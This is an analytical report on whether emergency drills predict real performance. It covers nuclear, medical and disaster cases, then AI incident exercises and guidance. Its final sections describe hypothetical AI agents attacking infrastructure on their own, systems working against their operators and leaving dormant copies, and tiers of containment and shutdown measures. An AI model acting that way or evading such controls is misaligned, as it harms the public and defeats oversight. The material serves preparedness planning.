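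Nuclear plants could provide a much closer test. Their staff classify accidents and notify the authorities under the same rules and 15-minute limits in drills and in real emergencies. But the NRC's indicator combines the two, as NRC staff insisted it should in the dispute over withdrawn declarations. In Canada, CNSC's *Radiological Emergencies Performance Index* (2015) also counts real emergencies together with drills and exercises in each quarter. Neither regulator seems to publish separate success rates for drills and real emergencies.

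Comparing success rates in drills and real emergencies would be fairly easy for the US industry as a whole. Suppose the rate is 96 per cent in drills and 86 per cent in real emergencies. About 46 independent real opportunities would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Each emergency declaration produces at least one classification and one notification, so 23 declarations would be enough. According to figures from Operations Support Services, power plants would take a little over three years to make that many declarations at the 2020 rate, and they declared emergencies more often in earlier years. More declarations would be needed if failures cluster in the same event, but a decade of records should be enough.

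The operators already hold these records, so it would take them very little extra work if the NRC asked for two percentages instead of one. The comparison would still be almost useless for judging a particular site, which might have only one real emergency in the period. Almost all the real emergencies would also be mild, and mild events don't call for a recommendation to evacuate or shelter. A good result would therefore support the drill scores for classification and notification, but it would not test the scores for recommendations.

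Drills can also miss faults that would make it impossible to classify a real emergency. An article by Lochbaum lists three plants, Kewaunee, Prairie Island and Crystal River 3, where NRC inspectors found between 2008 and 2011 that the radiation level for declaring an emergency was higher than the instrument could measure. In a drill, a controller can give the staff a reading above that level, and they will classify it correctly. In a real accident, the needle would stop at the end of its scale, so the drill would have predicted the wrong result even though it accurately measured the staff's knowledge of the rules.

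Lochbaum also describes how workers at the Perry plant in Ohio took 2 hours and 40 minutes in July 2004 to do a radiation assessment that should have taken 15 minutes. His list shows that serious failures happen despite regular exercises. But it doesn't include the number of successes, so it can't show how common such failures are or whether plants with poor drill scores have more of them.

### Decisions by a team

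The evidence is weaker for team decisions, and most of it comes only from simulators. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study by Gillen in which 40 two-pilot crews flew one emergency at high altitude and one at low altitude. At high altitude, the best predictor of success was whether the crew had identified the problem correctly. At low altitude, how well the crew managed time was a significant predictor. The Foundation says the high-altitude result agreed with earlier research in which a wrong first decision tended to make the situation deteriorate quickly.

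This suggests that evaluators should score a team's diagnosis separately from the actions that follow it. An emergency centre might carry out every step of a chlorine response perfectly after misjudging which way the gas was moving. Scoring the diagnosis would probably also make drills better at predicting real performance, because predictable exercises tend not to test whether a team can recognise the problem. But Gillen's study measured success in the simulator, so it doesn't test whether this is true.

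Hospitals run many team simulations, but here too researchers have seldom studied how the teams' patients fare afterward. *The Role of High-Fidelity Team-Based Simulation in Acute Care Settings*, a systematic review, found only four studies that tried to link simulation to patient outcomes. Two studied trauma teams, and two studied teams that assemble at short notice to resuscitate a patient. Most of the other researchers acknowledged that showing an effect on patients was outside their aims or would require a much larger study.

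Reviewers disagree about how favourable the medical evidence is. McGaghie, Draycott and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Impact of Simulation on Translational Patient Outcomes*, conclude that under the right conditions the benefits of simulation training carry over to patient care and public health. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* is more cautious. It reports that team simulation in maternity care has been associated with fewer nerve injuries to babies during birth, but that the findings were not consistently statistically significant. It adds that most studies of patient outcomes were small, took place at one hospital and followed patients only briefly.

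The two reviews disagree less than they seem to, because "the right conditions" are missing from much ordinary training. The cautious interpretation is safer for emergency exercises, because they rarely offer the repeated practice and close feedback of a good medical programme.

Both reviews also examine whether training improves care, which is a different question from predictive validity. A regulator who reads drill scores wants to know whether the teams with higher scores will perform better. Training could help every maternity team equally, which would benefit patients even if the scores didn't predict which team was best. A drill could also be an excellent way to find the weak teams without teaching anybody anything.

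### Coordination between organisations

Evidence that drill results predict real performance is scarcest for large exercises, which mainly test whether organisations can work together. The closest study is *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* (Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger, 2013), which scored hospitals across a US state on objective measures in a tabletop exercise about a hazardous-materials accident. Hospitals that had joined at least three exercises in the preceding three years did significantly better than the rest.

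Hospital size, teaching status, the staff's years of experience in emergency planning and the amount of recent training made no significant difference. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that large and well-funded hospitals both hold more exercises and score better. Enthusiasm could still explain the result, because a hospital with a keen emergency planner will probably join more exercises and also keep its plans in better order. It would do well even if its staff learned nothing from the exercises.

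Agboola and colleagues also measured the outcome in another exercise, not a real accident. Staff who have sat through several tabletops know what a moderator is likely to ask and which answers sound complete, so practice could raise a hospital's score without making it any better at decontaminating patients. The study also counted how many exercises a hospital had held but did not compare how well it had done in them. The result supports holding more exercises, but it offers no direct evidence that a hospital with a high score would do better in a real accident than one with a low score.

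Coordination is hard to study partly because each emergency involves a different set of organisations. A county may work well with one nuclear plant's staff and badly with another's, so its drill score depends partly on its partners. If a neighbouring brigade that missed the exercise later helps fight a fire at a chemical works, the group responding is different from the one that was scored.

Emergencies that strike many places at once would best test whether drill results predict real performance. A severe heatwave can fill 60 hospitals in the same week, about the number needed to detect a correlation of 0.35 between the two. The hospitals would face broadly the same problem, and researchers could compare simple measures, such as how long each took to call in extra staff or open more beds. There should be plenty of earlier exercises to draw on. In a 2008 survey of US local health departments,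 72 per cent had taken part in a functional exercise during the previous year and 49 per cent in a full-scale one.

However, the exercises would need common tasks and scoring rules, and somebody would have to set these before the heatwave. Researchers who started afterwards would have to compare one hospital's tabletop with another's full-scale exercise, and choose the measures of real performance when everyone already knew which hospitals had coped.

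## Real emergencies that followed drills

Researchers have rarely compared drill scores with real performance, so arguments about drills rely heavily on individual disasters. Official investigators often examine what responders had rehearsed. They sometimes find that an exercise had already exposed the fault, but such a finding helps only if someone then fixes the problem.

### Correcting a fault

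Players and evaluators normally hold a debrief as soon as the exercise ends, while they still remember it. The evaluators then record each fault in an after-action report. The organisation works out the cause, assigns one person to fix it by a set date, and then has staff repeat the task to check that the fix works.

Suppose the emergency centre at the chlorine works took twelve minutes to warn the school because the only copy of the school's number was in a locked office. Posting the number beside every telephone would remove the cause, which telling staff to be quicker would not. The site manager could give the shift supervisor a week to post it. The best check would be to have a different shift make the call one night without notice.

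FEMA gives states 120 days to correct the most serious findings, while the NRC's 2026 guidance sets more flexible targets for plant operators. Operators typically correct a weakness in the most important functions, such as classifying the accident, within 90 days, and a weakness in other required functions within 180 days. Other weaknesses can wait for the next two-year exercise cycle. Inspectors apply these targets flexibly, partly because finding the cause of a weakness can take 60 days or longer. If an operator misses a target, they review its priorities and the reasons for the delay.

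The guidance also covers weaknesses that an operator's own critique misses. If the critique of a full-scale exercise misses a weakness that made staff fail a scored opportunity, the finding is White. Any other omission is Green. Inspectors also look for weaknesses behind a good result, such as when staff declare the right class of emergency based on a wrong reading, or succeed only because a controller gave them a hint. The critique has to record both, because in a real accident the wrong reading could lead to the wrong class and nobody would be there to give the hint.

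The NRC may require another exercise if a plant performs so poorly in a graded one that inspectors can't conclude that it would protect the public. But the NRC cautions that a single later result may not show whether a correction has worked, because a problem might recur once even after an effective correction, and a success might be the work of one well-drilled team.

Passing a task once after a remedy is weak evidence that the remedy worked. Suppose staff used to fail the task 30 per cent of the time. They will pass the next attempt 70 per cent of the time if the remedy does nothing, and 95 per cent of the time if it cuts failures to 5 per cent. Three passes in a row are stronger evidence, since they would happen 34 per cent of the time with the useless remedy and 86 per cent with the good one. The NRC tells inspectors to judge a correction by the whole history of the problem, including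 real events, and to ask whether several failures with different apparent causes share a deeper cause.

Large national exercises need the same follow-up. The Congressional Research Service (2024) warns that the benefits of the US government's national exercises may be lost unless someone is accountable for recording and acting on the results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended better tracking. The Department of Homeland Security agreed and set up a system for resolving issues.

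### Conditions that nobody rehearsed

Even a well-run correction process can't fix a fault that the exercise could not reveal. At about 11 p.m. on Friday 14 February 2014, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground store for radioactive waste in New Mexico, released radioactive material. *Emergency Preparedness and Response* (2014), a recommendation from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites, explains why responders could not classify the release. The plant's hazard assessment had not considered a release when the mine was empty or when no work was going on underground, and its criteria for declaring an emergency began with something a person would see, such as a vehicle on fire.

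Sites base their exercise scenarios on the same assessments, so an omission there tends to reappear in the drills. Staff could have rehearsed a vehicle fire perfectly without learning that they had no way to classify a release that nobody saw start. The board's staff also found that few, if any, of the weapons sites had scheduled exercises for evening or night shifts. The sites could easily have fixed this, since each one is quiet for part of the day.

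The drills before the Fukushima Daiichi disaster had a much larger omission. Japan had held national nuclear drills for about a decade, but a parliamentary inquiry reported in 2012 that they had not prepared officials for a severe accident or for one that coincided with a natural disaster. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power. A tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators and some of its batteries, and three reactors melted down.

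The drills could not have shown how the response would work without power, telephones or passable roads. Staff in the plant's emergency centre believed for hours that a cooling system at Unit 1 was running when it had largely stopped. The government's investigators found that the operators had no practical experience with that system. The parliamentary commission found that only about a fifth of the host town's residents knew about the accident when the government ordered the first evacuation that evening.

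One preparation that did help at Fukushima Daiichi came from an earlier, milder emergency. In 2007 an earthquake jammed the door of the emergency room at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant. TEPCO then built earthquake-resistant emergency centres at its plants. The one at Fukushima Daiichi opened less than a year before the tsunami, and staff ran the response from it.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster came much sooner after an exercise. In late March 2010, the U.S. Coast Guard led a national exercise simulating a collision between an oil tanker and another ship off the coast of Maine. About four weeks later, on 20 April, the drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers.

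The exercise had rehearsed the national command structure that the government soon needed, but for a tanker spill, which is limited to the oil on board. By the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's figures, the well leaked for 87 days and released about 210 million gallons, which works out at roughly 57,000 barrels a day. Engineers had to stop a leak about 1,500 metres under water, and officials had to plan without knowing its size. Their early public estimates were 1,000 and then 5,000 barrels a day. Planners had considered such an accident before, in the national exercise of 2002, which included a well out of control off Louisiana. But an organisation can forget an exercise in eight years, and many of the people involved would have moved on.

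The presidential commission that investigated the spill also criticised BP's response plan, in which the company claimed it could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. Skimmers collected about 3 per cent of the spilled oil. The kind of equipment drill described earlier would show whether skimmers reached the site on time, but not how much oil they would pick up in open water. Nobody can safely rehearse the recovery at full scale, so officials have to check the claimed capacity another way.

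Britain's pandemic exercises also prepared for a threat that differed from the real one. *Crisis exercises*, by Rouse and Parker, cites a 2021 parliamentary report on the response to covid-19, which found that two national exercises, Winter Willow and Cygnus, had not directly tested a disease with its characteristics. Both had rehearsed pandemic influenza. The planners had taken their assumptions from the government's register of national risks, so the exercises had the same gaps as the register, much as drills at the waste store would have had the same gaps as its hazard assessment.

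Every scenario omits nearly everything that could happen, so anyone can criticise an exercise for leaving something out. The criticism is stronger when planners could have foreseen the missing condition and reasonably included it. It is strongest for the waste store, where the missing condition was an empty mine at night. It is also strong for Fukushima, since Japan has frequent earthquakes and a major one had hit a nuclear plant in 2007. It is weaker for the 2010 oil exercise, because a tanker collision was a realistic danger too and planners can't rehearse both in one exercise.

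### A fault that the exercise exposed

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena in England. The police had held a large counter-terrorism exercise, Winchester Accord, at a nearby shopping centre a year earlier. The public inquiry, chaired by John Saunders, examined both the attack and the exercise in its 2022 volume on the emergency response.

A single police officer, the force duty officer, had to direct the first response to an attack, activate the command structure and keep the ambulance and fire services informed. The exercise had shown that these tasks could overwhelm the officer, and that the other services might then not get enough information. The inquiry found that Greater Manchester Police had known about the problem before the attack and had not solved it.

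On the night, the duty officer was quickly overloaded. He activated the plan for an attack by roaming gunmen but did not tell the other emergency services. A fire service liaison officer could not reach him by phone. Fire crews gathered at a station some distance away and reached the arena more than two hours after the explosion. For about the first 40 minutes, only one paramedic was in the room where the bomb had gone off. Saunders concluded that one of the victims, John Atkinson, would probably have survived with better care.

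The duty officer's job failed in the emergency in much the same way as it had in the exercise, so a better scenario would have added little. The police needed to move some of the officer's tasks to other people, then repeat the exercise to see whether the new arrangement could handle the calls. Retraining one officer would probably not have been enough, since the next person on duty would have faced the same number of calls.

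A regulator who read only a list of completed exercises would have counted Winchester Accord in the force's favour. For a fault of this kind, evidence that it has been fixed matters much more than the date of the exercise.

### Links that the drill took for granted

Some exercises test each organisation but assume that information will pass between them. An explosion at the Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, on the night of 28 August 2008 showed that communication can fail even when the telephones work. The explosion killed two workers, and the US Chemical Safety Board investigated.

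County dispatchers could see and hear that something serious had happened. A guard at the plant told them there was an emergency but would not say what had exploded or which chemicals were involved. The county eventually advised about 40,000 people to stay indoors without clear information from the plant about the danger.

An evaluator in a notification exercise like EPA's could easily have rated that call a success, because somebody answered and the caller could have noted the time. A proper test of the link would have the dispatcher ask which chemical had escaped, how much, and in which direction it was moving, and an evaluator would score the answers. The drill should use whoever answers the telephone at night, since that person may have been told to say nothing. The accident is better evidence of what a drill should include than that any particular drill misled people.

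At Fukushima, the plan assumed that national, local and company officials would gather at an emergency centre about five kilometres from the plant. The earthquake cut the centre's power and most of its communications, and many of the officials could not get there. The building also had no filters to keep out radioactive material, so the staff abandoned it on 15 March. Another ministry had recommended this kind of protection in 2009, but the nuclear regulator had not provided it. As in Manchester, a known problem had not been fixed, although at Fukushima an inspection had found it rather than a drill.

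After the Deepwater Horizon spill, coordination broke down between federal and local government. Louisiana's local leaders were used to hurricanes, in which the federal government supports state and local authorities, but in a major oil spill the federal government takes charge. Many local leaders resented this and competed for floating barriers to protect their own coasts, even if the barriers were more useful elsewhere. Even a successful exercise in Maine could not have settled this disagreement with Louisiana's parish presidents.

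The exercise planner can sometimes find these links by marking every point in the events list where a controller supplies information that another organisation would have to supply in a real event. If the controller in the chlorine drill always tells the county which gas has escaped, nobody has tested whether the works would do so.

### When rehearsal seems to have helped

Two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, killing three people at the scene and injuring more than 260. Every injured person who reached a hospital survived. Boston had held large regional exercises in 2011 and 2012, and the official after-action report credited years of joint planning, training and exercises for much of the success.

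This is believable, because the response required the services to work together as they had practised. But the city was also unusually lucky, with doctors and ambulances already at the finishing line to treat runners and several major trauma hospitals only minutes away. The exercises probably helped, but nobody can say how many patients would have died without them. Staff from the agencies that organised the exercises also wrote the after-action report, so they had some reason to approve of them.

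An accident can also resemble an earlier exercise without any evidence that the exercise improved the response. In 2013 the Hanford nuclear site in Washington state rehearsed an earthquake that damaged several facilities at once. The scenario included the collapse of a tunnel at PUREX, a disused plutonium plant. In May 2017 part of the roof of a PUREX tunnel collapsed, though without an earthquake. Workers took cover, and monitoring found no release. The planners had identified the right weak point, but the real event was so much milder that it hardly tested what people had practised.

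### Whether faults recur across many sites

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's Recommendation 2014-1 is better evidence of how often organisations leave known faults uncorrected than any single disaster, because the Board's staff also looked at sites that had not had one. They reviewed weapons laboratories, production plants and clean-up sites by reading after-action reports and correction plans and watching exercises.

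They found that critiques were often superficial and played down serious findings while "conveying an aura of success". At the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, exercises had revealed late notifications and poor communication within the response team. The contractor nevertheless graded the 2011 exercise "satisfactory" and the 2012 exercise "successful". After questions from the board and its staff, it changed the grades to "unsatisfactory" and "marginal". The original grades would have badly misled anyone who relied on them.

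The way sites prepared for exercises was also a problem. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, staff had practised the exact scenario planned for a graded exercise, and the site changed the scenario only after the board's representatives objected. Hanford held preparatory drills immediately before its exercises, which the board compared to cramming for an exam.

The most worrying evidence was that faults persisted after sites had recorded them as corrected. Few sites checked whether their corrections had worked. In 2009 Department of Energy inspectors told Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico that responders could not use the emergency procedures effectively to protect people. Sandia reported completing all the corrections, but the board's staff found the same problems when they visited in 2013. Hanford entered recommendations from a 2010 visit in its tracking system and closed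 them, but the department's team observed the same issues in 2013.

The board had made this complaint in 1999, when it reported that sites tracked weaknesses poorly and that people were coming to accept them as inevitable because they kept recurring. The department responded with independent inspections about every three years, and inspectors returned the following year to check the corrections. According to the board, emergency programmes improved steadily.

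In about 2010 the inspectors switched to giving help on request and stopped issuing ratings and findings or tracking corrections. Independent reviews resumed in 2012, but with a narrower scope and without checks on whether corrections had worked. The board found that performance had meanwhile declined at some sites. Because performance had improved while outside follow-up was in place, this suggests that such follow-up matters, but doesn't prove it. Budgets and contractors may have changed over the same years, and the board had no common score for measuring the decline.

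The recommendation also uses "many" and "some" instead of numbers, and it doesn't report what share of findings recurred. Performance varied a good deal. The board praised the training at Hanford, Savannah River and the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, but criticised the exercises at the first two. It is reasonable to conclude that marking faults as closed without fixing them was a common problem across the weapons complex, but not that it happened at every site or most of the time.

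The recommendation itself followed a rather similar course. The Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2014-1, Emergency Preparedness and Response* (2018) lists more than three years of letters, plans and revised plans. The department issued a new emergency-management order in August 2016, but in February 2017 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reported only limited improvements in the conduct of exercises. The board's *Emergency Preparedness and Response at the Pantex Plant* (2015) is a separate recommendation about one of the sites.

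The board closed Recommendation 2014-1 in September 2017 because it concluded that the department's plan would not solve the problems. It objected that the department had marked some milestones as complete because sites intended to follow existing rules, even though the faults had developed under those rules. In January 2018, Hopkins (2018), a senior department official, told the board that the department had finished the last item in its plan, a standard method for assessing emergency programmes. Closing the recommendation and completing the plan on paper did not show that responders would perform better.

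The board approved the explanatory letter by three votes to two. The chairman, Sullivan, dissented, arguing in *Regarding Closed Board Recommendation 2014-1* that the weapons complex has hundreds of different facilities at ten sites and that the board should make specific recommendations for each. Bruce Hamilton, who also dissented, thought it confusing to close a recommendation while calling the response inadequate.

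Sullivan's objection is stronger against the remedies than against the evidence. Sandia and Hanford do different work and face different accidents, so they may well need different plans. But staff at both had recorded a problem as solved when it wasn't. Any site can check for that by having someone who did not make the correction test it some months later.

British evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Rouse and Parker describe a government digest of lessons from 24 British exercises and incidents since 2005. Communication and awareness of the situation were the most common themes, and they recurred for more than 13 years. The digest suggests that organisations were probably identifying lessons without learning them. That may be true, but the cases involved different organisations, and a fault in one county in 2006 and in another county in 2016 doesn't show that either failed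 to learn. "Communication" is also such a broad heading that almost any large emergency would produce a lesson under it.

### Why disasters can't give a rate

Manchester, Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon became famous because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often drills fail to prepare people. Suppose 200 organisations each hold an exercise and later face a real emergency, and 60 of them had left a serious fault uncorrected.

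| | Bad response | Good response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left a serious fault uncorrected | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Did not | 14 | 126 | 140 |
| Total | 26 | 174 | 200 |

Official inquiries would examine the 26 bad responses and find an ignored warning in 12 of them, or 46 per cent. Only 20 per cent of the organisations with an uncorrected fault responded badly, although a reader of the inquiries might conclude that an ignored warning usually leads to disaster. That is still twice the 10 per cent rate among the other organisations, so correcting faults would be well worth the effort. Nobody could calculate either rate from the inquiries alone, because they would cover only the bad responses.

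The results of drills are often hard to obtain. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* notes that reports on the results of the large US national exercises are not public. Outsiders therefore can't check how often those exercises found faults that later caused trouble or that agencies corrected in time.

A drill's warnings look much clearer in hindsight. A large exercise might produce 40 findings. If each independently has a 5 per cent chance of resembling whatever goes wrong in the next real emergency, the chance that at least one will match is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. An investigator could therefore usually find something in the old report that seems to predict the emergency, even if nobody could have known beforehand which finding would matter.

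This objection is fairly weak against the warning from Winchester Accord. The warning concerned a specific job, the police knew about the problem from more than that one exercise, and failure in that job would obviously affect every other service. A vague finding that "communication could improve" would not deserve the same weight, even if communication later failed.

Researchers could test for hindsight bias by collecting old after-action reports from organisations that later handled emergencies well and from others that handled them badly, removing the names, and asking experienced evaluators which findings were urgent. If the evaluators picked out the faults that later caused harm more often than chance, the warnings were clear at the time. If they did not, the organisations still had good reason to correct the faults, but investigators should be slower to blame them for correcting the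 wrong ones first.

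## How AI incidents have been rehearsed so far

AI developers and governments have far fewer reports of past exercises to learn from than nuclear plants do. The AI exercises that organisers have described publicly date mostly from 2024 or later, and nearly all are discussions. They have helped people work out what a plan should contain, but they provide little evidence of how well anyone would carry it out.

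### CISA's tabletops and playbook

In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies, other federal agencies and foreign partners. SoS-VO's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, a summary of the agency's announcement, describes the earlier one as the federal government's first such exercise with the private sector. It lasted four hours and involved more than 50 experts, according to the blog post *CISA and JCDC Host AI Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise* (2025). The second was in San Francisco.

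According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to learn what information companies and agencies could share during an incident, how companies would respond as it developed, and where their plans were weak. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure also tested a draft playbook. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It is voluntary and deals mainly with sharing information.

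Testing a draft in discussion makes sense because a draft is easy to change. Players may find that two companies read the same instruction differently, or that neither knows which agency to call. But they won't learn whether a company's lawyers would let staff send anything on the first night, when nobody is sure what has happened.

CISA doesn't mention any scores. Its objectives are to "explore", "examine", "identify" and "assess", which would be hard to score because they aren't the observable objectives that Martin and colleagues recommended. That is acceptable in an exercise meant for learning, but it means nobody can cite the exercises as evidence that the companies were ready.

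According to the blog post, the first exercise was about attacks on AI-enabled systems. An AI system that breaks its operator's rules causes a different kind of incident, because the operator has to contain its own system. Several think tanks have run games about this kind of incident.

### Games about losing control of AI

RAND, a US research organisation, runs a series of games called "Day After AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) has no agreed definition, but often means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to sixteen people play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They need no preparation, and a game takes two hours. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. The crisis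 then changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again.

RAND ran one scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times over two months starting in spring 2025. In the first half, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running programs or sending messages. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take control of factories.

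All four groups discussed who was responsible for the attack, because the answer changed what they wanted to do. If China had launched it, players wanted to prepare for a confrontation in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so players looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres. All four groups also questioned whether the government could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale.

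Every group discussed responsibility, which isn't surprising because the scenario didn't say who was responsible and the organisers asked about it. The more useful finding is that the best responses to different culprits were incompatible, which a planner could easily overlook. The doubts about a shutdown are also useful, but further discussion won't settle them, because somebody would have to find out which machines exist, who can switch them off and how long that takes.

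The four groups had very different members. RAND's figures add up to 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials. Eleven of the officials played in the same group, while in another group nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. A concern that all four groups raised is therefore unlikely to reflect the habits of one profession. But a game played mostly by junior analysts can't show how cabinet members would behave. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between games, so differences between the groups would be hard to interpret.

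A second report in the series, RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026), covers seven two-hour games called Societal Warfare, held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, again advised the president. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and fears about its safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Notetakers filled in a standard template, which makes the seven games easier to compare.

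Players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage quickly enough to choose a response. They thought the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber measures might not be enough. They also warned that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. They added that the United States lacked good ways to coordinate a response with its allies.

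The notetakers could observe the difficulty in choosing a response. Every player was a federal official and no governor's office tried to reach Washington, so the warning about state officials is an opinion, though perhaps a well-informed one. RAND also reports the players' finding that hostile messages succeed because people already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. Nobody played the public, so the games can't show whether this is true of real Americans.

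The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes another simulation, held in Washington on 8 April 2025 during a Johns Hopkins University symposium. It began with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference followed, and then a possible discovery of AGI in China. Some players represented US agencies such as the CIA and others foreign actors, including China, so the American side faced people who could react to its decisions. The institute doesn't mention a score. One participant said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and RAND's Robot Insurgency players also thought the United States had not prepared a plan.

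### What companies have disclosed

AI companies have disclosed much less about their exercises. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, 9 October) that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the political backlash after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that teams at the company "discuss and work through" a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises. Anthropic declined to comment.

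Taken literally, OpenAI's statement describes tabletop exercises. It gives no dates, scenarios or results, and no indication of whether the engineers on call took part. The planning Curi describes focused mainly on educating members of Congress. A company could be well prepared to educate lawmakers and still be slow to stop a misbehaving agent.

Companies probably run more drills than the public record shows. Google's Disaster Recovery Testing shows that a large software company can rehearse failures on live systems for years, and others may do the same without announcing it. Think tanks hold games partly to publish what they learn, whereas a company has little to gain from describing its weak points. A company that has published no exercises may still have held some, but outsiders have no reason to give it credit for them.

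### Duties to report and duties to rehearse

Rules for AI developers cover how to report an incident in much more detail than how to practise responding to one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these rules.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
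| California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | 72 hours for a safety incident |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The two state laws are binding, and also require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Zhang and colleagues describe duties to assess models, plan safeguards and report incidents, but don't mention a duty to hold exercises. A developer that promised drills in its California framework would presumably have to hold them.

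A company can meet a reporting deadline and still respond badly. Suppose an engineer discovers at 3 a.m. that an AI agent is interfering with a hospital's equipment, and the company has 24 hours to report it. Nobody with the authority to stop the agent answers the phone until 11 a.m., so it keeps running for eight hours after the discovery. The company still sends its report at 2 a.m. the next day, an hour before the deadline.

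Mandatory incident reports help people plan exercises by showing which incidents actually happen. US nuclear plants must report emergencies and also practise reporting them in graded exercises.

By December 2025, twelve AI companies had also published safety policies. These set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and list the safeguards a model needs once it crosses them. Zhang and colleagues count contingency planning for emergencies among the elements of such a policy, but a company can have a plan that nobody has practised. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised exercises to check that it was ready for incidents such as a breach involving a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These promises are voluntary, and companies can withdraw them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if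 its safety measures were inadequate, so a promise from an older policy may no longer apply.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. The title refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

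The guidance sets out separate stages for preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It mainly covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a legal summary in National Law Review, lists drills, severity scoring and independent auditors among the practices for the preparation stage. Because the guidance is voluntary, companies can decide how demanding drills should be and how often to hold them.

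According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should also have people and AI systems try to defeat the controls before relying on them, and check that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent. These checks are necessary, but they mostly test equipment. If an engineer presses the shutdown button in a planned test and the agent stops, the company learns that the button works, but not whether the night shift would recognise the problem and feel entitled to press it.

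The guidance follows the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. *AI incident response sketching problem space*, a set of NIST slides (Raunak and Cihon, May 2026), quotes the task that the plan gave NIST. The task includes standards, best practices and technical capabilities such as "fly-away kits", equipment that a response team can take to the site of an incident. An exercise could test a kit by timing how long a team takes to get it working on an unfamiliar company's system.

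### Proposals for handling AI emergencies

Researchers have proposed fuller plans, some of which call for exercises. In a July 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues recommend that developers write clear rules for raising the alarm and hold regular training exercises to make sure the rules work. They also found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

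Exercises are hard to score without a threshold for raising the alarm. If an AI company has nothing like the preset conditions from which a nuclear plant's response is timed, an evaluator can record that staff raised the alarm after 50 minutes but can't say whether they were late. The company could set a provisional threshold, try it in an exercise and revise it if it proved too sensitive.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) focuses on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. It separates accidental incidents from adversarial ones. Accidental incidents, such as many agents interacting too quickly for people to supervise, need automatic "circuit-breakers" like the halts that stop trading on a falling stock market. Adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately works against its operators, need people with authority to take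 increasingly drastic steps.

| Severity | Measures against accidents | Measures against an adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI systems as a defence |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
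| Class 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, despite catastrophic side effects |

The table gives a rough idea of which measures people could rehearse for real. A company can trigger many Class 0 measures on its own test systems every week. Nobody can cut off a country's electricity for practice, so governments would have to rehearse most Class 2 measures through discussion and simulation.

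Gruetzemacher also divides the response into two steps. Responders first contain the AI system, then remove the threat before lifting containment, because an adversarial system might have left dormant copies on other machines. An exercise that ended as soon as the agent stopped would skip the second step, which may be the harder one.

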